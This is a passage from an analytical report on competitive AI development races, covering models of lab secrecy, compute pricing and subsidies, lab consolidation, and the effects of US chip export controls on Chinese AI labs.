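The revised advice also has weaknesses. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat decisiveness as given and known to both sides, but they expect it to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for something that works. Publishing capabilities could raise decisiveness by moving a race from search towards iteration, because a rival that sees a result knows it is possible and may learn how to achieve it. Suppose that *m* is 5 in their illustration and openness is the safer policy. If openness raised *m*, the advice would reverse before *m* reached 6, because openness at the higher value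 would have to be compared with secrecy at 5.

Decisiveness changed during the race for the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb required, and the United States was spending heavily. Secrecy increased as the race became more decisive, which fits the model's advice. But because secrecy and certainty grew together, historians can't easily tell how much of the added risk came from each.

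### When a lab chooses what to reveal

Both models treat information as a condition imposed on all the players, but Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that states may choose to reveal their capabilities or to spy. Labs also choose what to reveal. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. In doing so, it warned the software's maintainers and showed competitors what it had built.

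*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but a rival may infer from it that the lab is ahead, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. The rival then decides whether to speed up. Labs with a valuable lead have the most to lose if it does, so they stay silent more often than others.

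A regulator who wants fewer secrets might reward labs for issuing warnings. In Ding's numerical illustration, raising a lab's return on reporting from 4 to 7 makes warnings more common, but the share that lead the rival to accelerate rises from 61 to 100 per cent. Public warnings reduce the probability of an accident by 0.024 percentage points at the lower return but increase it by 0.077 points at the higher one. The probability that a lab issuing a warning is advanced stays at about 60 per cent, so an official who examined only the published warnings would see almost no sign that the rival's behaviour had changed.

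Ding also considers adding a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings. At the lower return, this cuts the share of public warnings that provoke acceleration from 61 to 8 per cent and increases the reduction in accident risk to 0.159 points. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the confidential reports. Even so, the choice of audience may matter as much as the choice between secrecy and openness.

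### Does secrecy breed suspicion?

The evidence on whether secrecy makes rivals more hostile comes mostly from relations between states. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, written in September 1945, Stimson (1945) advised Truman to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the atomic bomb. He warned that if the United States went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and lead to an all-out effort to build a bomb. He cared less about whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build it than about whether it would then be a willing partner.

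This was a well-placed official's prediction, and we can't know what would have happened had Truman approached Moscow as Stimson advised. Stimson himself mentioned evidence that Soviet work might already have begun, in which case later distrust was not its original cause. The case also doesn't closely match Armstrong and colleagues' secret race, because the world knew that the United States had the bomb and the remaining secret was how to make it. Stimson's remedy did not depend on revealing that secret, as Robert Patterson noted when he endorsed the approach in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*.

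Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the late 1950s as a case where secrecy raised the risk. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, American planners could not check the claim, and the United States hurried to catch up. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates had been wrong, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Yet by 1965 the American total had passed a thousand, so most of the build-up came after the United States had learned of its mistake. Their example of dangerous openness is the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme he had been content to leave behind schedule. The cases show that secrecy and openness can each raise the risk, but with one case for each combination of secrecy and gap, they can't show which effect is more common.

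Statistical evidence links the ability to watch a rival with less conflict. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) examines reconnaissance satellites and disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke report that other countries were less likely to attack a state with such satellites in a major dispute, even after allowing for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They argue that surprise attacks are harder when the target can see them coming. That could happen without any change in how the two states feel about each other, so the finding supports transparency more than it supports the claim that secrecy raises enmity.

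Stimson's word was "distrust", whereas *e* measures how much a lab minds a rival's success. A lab might not mind much and still believe that the rival will never slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this belief separately. Two firms develop a dangerous technology until they choose to stop, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. Trust is a firm's belief that its rival is rational rather than a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or race to the end, and quicker detection can at first make matters worse by tempting each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh vary trust and the speed of detection independently, but a policy of secrecy could easily reduce both, which could make a race more dangerous even if *e* stayed at 0.5.

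Ding cites a recent case in which OpenAI, by its own account, began a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone outside the company had made a breakthrough. Labs that keep their results secret may still leave their rivals with rumours, and a rival can respond to a rumour as quickly as to an announcement, with less idea of how far behind it is. But OpenAI's haste doesn't show how much enmity it felt, since a lab with no ill will towards its competitor might have hurried just as much.

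## Changing the price of compute and the number of labs

Governments can also change the inputs to a race. A tax on data centres makes compute more expensive, a subsidy makes it cheaper, and a merger leaves fewer labs to share it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked how a change in the price of compute would affect what labs spend on safety. In their model, labs have to buy their capability, which the race models they built on treat as given.

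### What labs do with their compute

Each lab buys compute at a price *r* per unit and divides it between safety research (*x* units) and performance (*y* units). Performance follows a power law:

*p* = *By*^β.

One per cent more compute raises performance by β per cent, and *B* measures how productive the lab's compute is to begin with. Experiments on neural networks have found roughly this pattern. Safety follows a similar rule:

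*s* = *Ax*^α / *p*^θ.

Here *s* is the odds that the lab causes no disaster, so *s* = 9 means nine to one, or a 90 per cent chance. *A* and α play the same role for safety as *B* and β do for performance, though Jensen and colleagues have much less evidence that safety research follows such a law.

The parameter θ represents the safety tax. A one per cent increase in performance lowers the odds of safety by θ per cent, unless the lab buys more safety research to compensate. θ could be negative if only safe systems perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

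A lab's chance of winning equals its share of all the labs' performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, there is no prize and each lab loses *d*. Every lab pays for its compute whatever the outcome. In the main version each lab can cause a disaster independently, and in a variant only the winner can. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the game with algebra, so they found equilibria by computer and tested each of their claims at many parameter values.

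### When dearer compute makes labs safer

Their first claim is that, when labs are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, put the formula for performance into the one for safety:

*s* = (*A*/*B*^θ) × *x*^α / *y*^(θβ).

If a lab halves the compute it uses for both safety research and performance, the reduction in safety research divides the odds of a safe outcome by 2^α, while the lower performance multiplies them by 2^(θβ). The odds improve if θβ > α, or equivalently θ > α/β. More expensive compute therefore helps when the cut in performance reduces risk by more than the cut in safety research increases it.

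A lab facing a higher price might not cut both uses equally, however. For two identical labs the equilibrium conditions settle this (own derivation). Each lab buys compute for either use until the last unit is worth what it costs, which gives

money spent on safety: *rx* = ασ(½ + *d*)/(1 + *s*)

money spent on performance: *ry* = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + *d*)/(1 + *s*)]

where σ = (*s*/(1 + *s*))² is the chance that neither lab causes a disaster. The ¼ is there because 1 per cent more performance raises a lab's chance of winning an even race by a quarter of a percentage point. The term after it is the safety the lab gives up in exchange.

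Neither right-hand side contains the price, so at a given level of safety, labs spend the same amount of money whatever compute costs. Doubling the price therefore halves both *x* and *y*, and the argument about halving applies. The resulting change in *s* alters spending a little, but for the values used below it never reverses the direction of the effect.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, as in Jensen and colleagues' illustration, and that θ is 1.1. The threshold is 1, so more expensive compute lowers the risk of disaster, but only slightly. With *A* = 10, *B* = 1 and *d* = 1, doubling the price from 1 to 2 lowers it from 15.2 to 15.0 per cent (own calculation).

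### If labs learn to need less compute

β is the sort of number Lucas worried about. It summarises how labs turn compute into performance with methods they developed at the old price, and a higher price gives them a reason to look for others. They could put more effort into better algorithms or data, neither of which the model includes as something to buy. Chinese labs, which have had to work around American limits on chip exports, have faced an incentive of this kind.

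If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the threshold rises from 1 to 1.25. θ is still 1.1, so a price rise now makes labs less safe. The break-even value of β is 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45, so a fall of about 9 per cent is enough to reverse the effect of a price rise (own calculations). The threshold depends on the ratio of α to β. If labs economised equally in safety research and both exponents fell to 0.4, the threshold would stay at 1 and a price rise would still make labs safer.

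By contrast, *A*, *B* and *d* don't appear in the threshold. A rise in *B* makes labs less safe at every price if θ is positive, but it doesn't change the direction of the price effect. Such changes still matter because an adviser has to compare the old price and methods with the new price and methods. The table gives the risk of disaster in both situations (own calculations, with the values above).

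| Labs' methods | Old price | Doubled price |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15.2% | 15.0% |
| *B* rises by 10 per cent | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| β falls to 0.4, with the same performance from the compute a lab used before | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| β falls to 0.4, with 35 per cent more performance from that compute | 16.9% | 17.2% |

With a more productive *B*, the price rise still lowers risk, from 15.9 to 15.7 per cent. But if the price rise is what led labs to raise *B*, the policy has increased risk from 15.2 to 15.7 per cent. In the third row, the price rise itself raises risk, yet the risk after the policy is 14.8 per cent, below the original 15.2, because labs now get less out of extra compute and have less reason to buy it for the race.

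A 3.2 per cent gain in productivity, *B*, cancels the entire benefit of doubling the price of compute. The advice is more robust if θ is well above the threshold. With θ at 2, labs would have to raise *B* by 19 per cent to cancel the benefit of a doubled price, or halve β to reverse the direction of the price effect (own calculations). Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier systems, so it is hard to say which case is more realistic. But most labs could probably find 3 per cent more performance if their largest input doubled in price.

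Labs can also protect their research by cutting the compute they use to serve customers, a third use of compute that Gan (2026) adds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The paper quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. If chips became more expensive, a lab with such a pool could ration customers, and the race would then slow less than the model predicts. Labs can ration only so much, because customers also bring in money and there may be little customer compute to cut. Gan finds from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending already goes to uses other than serving paying customers.

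The timing of these reactions also matters. Jensen and colleagues modeled compute partly because labs can change how much of it they buy more easily than they can change their research staff. Developing new algorithms presumably takes longer than changing either. A tax on compute might therefore work roughly as predicted for a year or two and then become less effective, and an early evaluation would miss these reactions.

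### A very large subsidy for one lab

Jensen and colleagues find that if a government can charge labs different prices, it can make disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving one lab a large enough discount. The other labs then practically can't compete, so the favoured lab can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety. The claim requires *d* to be above zero, so that a rival with almost no chance of the prize still wants to avoid a disaster and has little reason to take risks.

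The discount has to be very large to lower the risk of disaster. In the example above, cutting one lab's price by 99 per cent lowers the risk from 15.2 to about 10 per cent (own calculation). Smaller discounts can raise the risk, because the lab uses some of the cheaper compute to improve performance while its rival is still close enough to compete.

Jensen and colleagues give two caveats to this claim. First, their model holds the prize fixed, so performance determines who wins but not how much winning is worth. If labs also value performance for its own sake, for instance because they want advanced AI sooner, the favoured lab will keep spending on it and the claim is no longer strictly true. Second, no lab can enter or leave the race. Allowing exit would probably help, since a lab that closed could not cause a disaster.

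The claim also holds only if the rival accepts its position. A lab that has lost most of its chances because of a government's decision may gamble instead, like the trailing players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. It is also likely to ask its own government for help. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes how Chinese labs already benefit from state-guided equity funds, public investment in computing infrastructure and vouchers that cut *r* by lowering the cost of computing power.

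Suppose the American government gives its lab a 99 per cent discount and a rival government responds with a discount for its own lab. A 90 per cent discount brings the risk back up to about 14 per cent, which removes most of the benefit. A 99 per cent discount makes the labs level again, with compute a hundred times cheaper for both, and the risk is 16.8 per cent, higher than before either subsidy (own calculations). Wanting its own lab to stay in the race is enough reason for the rival government to respond this way, whether or not it cares about safety.

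With more modest subsidies, the choice of lab needs more care. When θ is fairly high, subsidising the more productive lab is better than subsidising the laggard, which would only bring the two closer together. In Jensen and colleagues' example, though, giving no subsidy is better still at the highest values of θ. Supporting the more careful lab is not always best either. If a careful lab is one that considers disaster worse, subsidising it can lead its reckless competitor to cut corners on safety. It is often safer to subsidise the reckless lab, because the careful one will not cut corners in response. A government that followed this advice would give every lab a reason to look reckless. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the government can observe what each lab is like.

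In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the model, Jensen writes that price changes do not seem an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for labs that pass a safety audit would probably be much better. The discount would reward *x* directly, but it would also give labs a reason to relabel capability work as safety work. Gan notes that such relabeling is hard to detect, partly because genuine safety research can also advance capabilities.

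### Fewer labs with more resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look at both the number of labs and the resources each one has. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom once it arrives.

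Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When the number of firms is below a critical market size, achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for them, and extra resources make it safer. Above that size, the expected payoff is negative, and extra resources make it more dangerous. Firms still race in that case because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win, as Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone.

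A small race built for illustration reproduces the change of sign (own construction, simpler than the published model). There are *N* labs with resources *R* each. A lab devotes a share *a* of its resources to speed and reaches AGI at a rate *aR* per period. AGI built in this way ends in disaster with probability *a*. The winner's prize is worth 1, a disaster costs every lab ℓ, and labs discount the future at a rate of 1 per period. When some lab reaches AGI, each lab can expect

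(1 − *a*)/*N* − *a*ℓ.

A lab that speeds up may create an AGI that would not otherwise have come in time to matter, or it may replace one that another lab was about to build. The richer the labs are, the more likely replacement is. If AGI is good for the average lab, a lab gains less by replacing an AGI than by creating an additional one, so richer labs have less reason to hurry. If AGI is bad for the average lab, the reverse holds, and richer labs have more reason to hurry. The effect of resources therefore changes sign where the expression above equals zero, which in equilibrium happens at *N* = 2 + 1/ℓ.

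If a lab's loss from disaster is half the value of the prize, the critical number is four. The table shows the probability that AGI ends in disaster when it arrives (own calculations).

| Number of labs | *R* = 1 | *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.9% | 26.8% |
| 3 | 32.3% | 31.1% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 6 | 34.8% | 35.6% |

More labs do not mean more danger in every model. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that a contest can be most reckless with two rivals. In that model, the least restrained player alone determines the risk to everyone, and players lose nothing directly by loosening their restraints. With more players, a slight advantage is less likely to decide who wins, so each has less to gain from recklessness. By Polborn's formula, two players are more dangerous than three only if the prize is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe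 (own calculation). That condition surely holds for society but may not for a company. Gan's model of racing labs also gives a mixed answer, because each lab keeps its own compute as others join. Under one assumption about the hazard, the labs may even slow down.

The disagreement matters for consolidation. A government that merges five labs into two makes the race safer if the labs were dividing a fixed pool, but may make it less safe if Polborn's earlier model is more accurate.

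### Would the number of labs stay put?

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can work on safety as well as capability. In the table, raising the resources of three labs from 1 to 10 lowers the risk from 32.3 to 31.1 per cent. If a fourth lab then joins, the risk rises to 33.3 per cent, so one new lab is enough to outweigh the benefit of the support.

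Support also makes joining the race more attractive. A lab that stays out cannot win the prize but would still suffer from a disaster, so its gain from entering is its payoff from racing minus its payoff from staying out. For a fourth lab, that gain is 0.079 of the prize when each lab has resources of 1, and 0.140 when each has 10 and the newcomer can get the same support (own calculations).

Closing labs has a similar effect. Suppose that starting a lab costs 0.075 of the prize and that each lab has resources of 1. Four labs will operate, because a fifth would gain only 0.071 by entering. If the government closes two, one newcomer can gain 0.091 by entering, and a second can then gain 0.079. Both gains exceed that cost, so the race returns to four labs unless the law keeps new ones out (own calculations).

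A cap on each lab's resources can raise the risk of disaster by drawing more labs into the race. If it halves what a lab may use, it may also roughly halve what a newcomer must spend to compete. In the same example, with *R* at 0.5 and the cost of entry at 0.0375, nine labs find it worthwhile to race instead of four. Their combined speed is about 20 per cent higher than before the cap, and the risk of disaster rises from 33.3 to 35.5 per cent (own calculations). The numbers are invented, and halving the entry cost is a strong assumption, since a newcomer also needs experienced researchers and data. But a modeller who fixed the number of labs at four would have predicted a slower race with no change in the risk.

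*The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models a winner-takes-all contest in which teams must invest in research to compete. Only the most competitive teams take part, and Naudé and Dimitri expect the difficulty of AGI to keep their number small. Consolidation is more likely to last when entry costs are that high. More expensive compute could even drive out the weakest existing labs, an effect Jensen and colleagues exclude. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right about fragmentation, a tax on compute could do more good by reducing the number of labs than by changing how much each one spends.

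A national government can only merge labs it has authority over. *Should there be just one western AGI project* points out that centralising Western development would leave fewer competing projects, but asks how much China would speed up in response. A merger meant to reduce competition among domestic labs might convince the Chinese government that the US had begun a state programme. In that case, the number of labs would fall, as the model assumes, but the remaining rival's resources, which the model holds fixed, would rise.

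Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider a policy of adding a public competitor that puts safety ahead of speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project can improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private labs to behave more cautiously. This depends on the project staying cautious once it is in the race. Its ministers would answer to voters and generals who might object to its coming second, and if it gave up its caution, it would just add another lab to the race.

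## US export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The policy makes compute scarce for Chinese labs and leaves other labs free to buy, roughly the reverse of the discount for a single lab that Jensen and colleagues modelled. It is also the best-observed case of a rival reacting to compute policy, because Chinese labs have had four years to respond and they publish many of their models.

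A race model can provide a reason for such controls. In the open race of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer risks when its lead is wider. With enmity at 0.5, controls that widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 would lower the risk of disaster from 60 to 40 per cent. But this calculation holds four things fixed: the compute left to the laggard, how efficiently it uses each chip, how openly it works, and how many chips its own country makes. The controls give Chinese labs and the Chinese government a reason to change all four. The benefit disappears if the laggard recovers all the lost ground, or if it recovers half of it and enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.625 (own calculations).

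### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 controls covered certain chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. One aim was to impair Chinese work on AI and supercomputing by cutting off high-end chips, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The main steps before and since were these:

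| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Severe limits on technology exports to the Chinese company Huawei |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Wider controls on AI chips |
| December 2024 | A further revision, aimed at China's ability to make advanced chips |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system in tiers |
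| May 2025 | An announcement that the government would not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, and formal repeal of most of the Diffusion Rule |

The US has loosened its export rules as well as tightened them. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that a relaxation of the rules shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. The speed of the best Nvidia chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 1.43 years, so the gap shrinks from about six and a half years of progress to about 2.6 (own calculation).

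Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent advanced American chips in a data centre abroad without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this route, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a rating that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach it (own calculation). The largest AI supercomputer in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*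 (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

As Sims's objection to Lucas would suggest, a Chinese lab that had seen three rounds of tightening by the end of 2024 had good reason to prepare for a fourth, even during a period of looser rules. A researcher who compares the weeks before and after a new rule will therefore miss any preparations the lab made earlier.

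### How much compute Chinese labs have

In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, the United States had about 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The dataset covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and it records where each machine is located, which may not be where its users are. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an estimate of ten to one.

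The controls explain only part of this gap. By Abiri's figures, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, so Chinese labs would probably have had less compute even without the controls.

Chinese firms also softened the controls by stockpiling chips before rules took effect and renting computing abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the controls as depending on three abilities: verifying who is using a chip after its sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping restricted parties from obtaining equivalent compute through the cloud or by combining weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that complied with them. The US government restricted the H800 as well in October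 2023, but the Chinese lab DeepSeek still used H800s for its later V3 and R1 models. Most race models contain no chip seller, so they cannot predict a response like Nvidia's.

Export controls may change the leader's compute as well as the laggard's. In November 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) appeared alongside a report that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen by 7 per cent since the end of October. Prices can fall for many reasons in a few weeks, but one would expect compute to get cheaper for American labs if a large group of customers had to leave the market. Cheaper compute would speed up the leader, so the controls would widen the gap more than a model with fixed American compute predicts.

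### Open models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. Chinese labs have released many such models. Alibaba published more than 100 from one family in 2024, and the start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot moved from a mix of open and closed releases to a more open approach. A lab that is short of chips has an extra reason to publish its weights, since other people can then run and improve its model on their own machines.

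In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between American policy and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted "forks", the copies developers make of a public project to use or change it. They studied four policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each event, they compared weekly forks of language-model projects with the week before, separately for China and the United States. They used forks of other projects as a comparison, to remove the effect of anything that influenced all of a country's developers alike.

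Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project in the Chinese series and by 0.012 in the American one. The Chinese increase equals about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks (own arithmetic). The two countries differed most around the export rules that directly limited compute.

Jin and colleagues used a crude method to tell the countries apart. They assigned a fork to China if it happened in hours 0 to 17 of the day and to the United States if it happened later, so the Chinese series covers 18 hours and the American series six. If the hours are in universal time, as they are in GitHub's public records, the Chinese series also includes the European working day and the American morning. The Chinese series probably starts with more forks because it covers more of the day, so the same percentage growth would produce a larger rise in its count.

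The events are also imperfect tests of export controls, because the CHIPS Act was mainly a subsidy and DeepSeek published V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 rule. The V3 release alone could have drawn developers to language-model projects. Even with perfect data on location, comparing the weeks before and after an event cannot show what Chinese developers would have done without it. Forks also don't measure whether anyone's models improved. Jin and colleagues describe their result only as an association.

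China's support for open software also began well before the controls. Its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open and collaborative innovation, and its 14th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2021, made open source part of national digital policy. The controls probably made this strategy more attractive, but how much more is unknown because every Chinese lab faced both.

Releasing models openly changes the race, whatever the reason for it. American and Chinese developers adopted DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models at similar rates just after release, and researchers at American companies also use them. In a race model with two labs and private technology, a discovery by the laggard helps only the laggard. If the laggard publishes its discovery, the leader and any third lab that might enter can use it too.

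### Would the efficiency have come anyway?

A lab with fewer chips has more to gain from methods that need less computing. Jin and colleagues also looked for a shift toward such methods. They counted AI papers on six subjects, including ways of compressing models, adapting them with less computing, and running them on small devices. After the third quarter of 2022, China's count grew relative to America's.

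The comparison used numbers of papers, though, and Chinese AI research as a whole was growing faster than American research. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers a quarter, and one in ten is about efficiency. If China's total rises to 2,000 and America's to 1,500, China will publish 50 more efficiency papers than America, even though the proportion is still one in ten in both countries. Comparing the share of each country's papers that are about efficiency would have been more informative.

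The research group Epoch AI provides better evidence on what labs can do with little compute. It estimates how much computing went into training each model and scores the models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The table shows some of its estimates for 2025.

| Model | Country | Published | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | US | February | 350 | 138.7 |
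| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | August | 3.6 | 138.5 |
| GPT-5 | US | August | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November | 4.2 | 145.1 |

Six months after Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3.1 matched its score with about 1 per cent of the computing. That same month OpenAI, which faced no export controls, published gpt-oss-120b, a small open-weight model with a similar score from a similar amount of computing. Most of the gain over Grok 3 was evidently available to any competent lab that wanted to use less computing, whether or not it was short of chips. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored almost six points more than gpt-oss-120b with the same computing, which may mean that Chinese labs are more efficient, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

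Training costs were also falling before the controls began. According to Abiri, training a model to the level of GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 by 2022, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year (own arithmetic). Cheaper chips explain some of that fall. The controls can't have started the rest, and customers everywhere reward labs for lowering their costs.

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The computing that produced those answers is not counted in the new model's total, so a lab that distils looks more efficient than it is. Its efficiency also depends on access to the leader's models, which the leading labs can reduce without any change in the law. Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed Chinese developers, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. Race models usually treat the laggard's technology as its own,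 but with distillation the leader can partly decide how productive the laggard's chips are.

A release by Z.ai shows why it is hard to tell when a company began responding to export controls. On 23 November 2026, four days after the remote-access rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times as large. Such a design takes more than four days to develop, so the rule did not cause it. Z.ai may have developed it because chips had been scarce for four years, because it expected more scarcity, or simply because it wanted to sell a cheaper product.

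### Chinese chips and the firms that sell to China

The controls also raise the return on making chips in China, since Chinese producers no longer compete with the best foreign ones. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers the best causal evidence that Chinese firms respond to this kind of incentive. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The paper compares firms affected by the restrictions with firms whose imports narrowly escaped them. The two groups should have been alike in most other ways, so the unaffected firms give some idea of what the affected firms would have done without the restrictions.

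The affected firms sharply cut their imports of the controlled goods. Relative to the comparison group, their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent, their patenting by 41.3 per cent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 per cent. Patents in related technologies rose most, by 65.1 per cent, but patents on other subjects also rose, by 41.6 per cent. Export controls can therefore prompt a lot of research, but these figures don't show whether that research replaces the missing goods. Leading AI chips are harder to replace than many of the goods on the 2007 list, and more patents would not supply a lab that needs 100,000 fast chips next year.

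CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers thirty semiconductor companies based in the United States and allied countries. These are the firms that lost the right to sell, so the study does not show how Chinese buyers or chipmakers responded. Abiri nevertheless cites it in a passage about how controls led Chinese firms to adapt. He writes that affected companies increased their research and patenting, and suggests that the controls strengthened competitive capabilities.

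The study's findings are reassuring for the sellers, but weak. In the two years after October 2022, affected companies increased research spending by 68 per cent over the previous two years, and unaffected ones by 27 per cent. CSIS suggests that the AI boom may explain the difference, because the companies affected by the 2022 controls were the ones selling to AI data centres. Patent data for that period had not yet appeared, but after the 2019 limits on Huawei, affected companies' patents rose by 21 per cent and unaffected companies' by 12 per cent. Investors were more pessimistic about lost sales to China. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, an analysis by the New York Federal Reserve found that export controls cut the market value of American suppliers by $130 billion. An adviser who wants the controls to preserve an American lead for decades has to consider the loss of revenue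 that would pay for the next generation of chips.

As with openness, China's policy of self-reliance is older than the chip controls. The 13th Five-Year Plan made it a national priority in 2016. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that China has since increased its investment in advanced chips and taken market share from American firms, but that the controls have limited its access to the equipment it needs for the next generation. The equipment rules restrict China's response to the controls, because without them Chinese chipmakers could freely buy the machines to make replacement chips.

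### How far behind Chinese labs remain

The clearest evidence that the controls have some effect is that Chinese labs have not caught up. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

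Other measures give a smaller gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent (Caixin Global, 2026). Such percentages are hard to interpret, because models can differ little on an ordinary test and a great deal on a demanding one. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some analysts thought it could narrow the American lead to weeks (Shen, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). Three days later, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the results of a government test. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). By early December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached the level of one proprietary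 American model within 93 days, but the top closed models were still 11 or 12 points ahead on another index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

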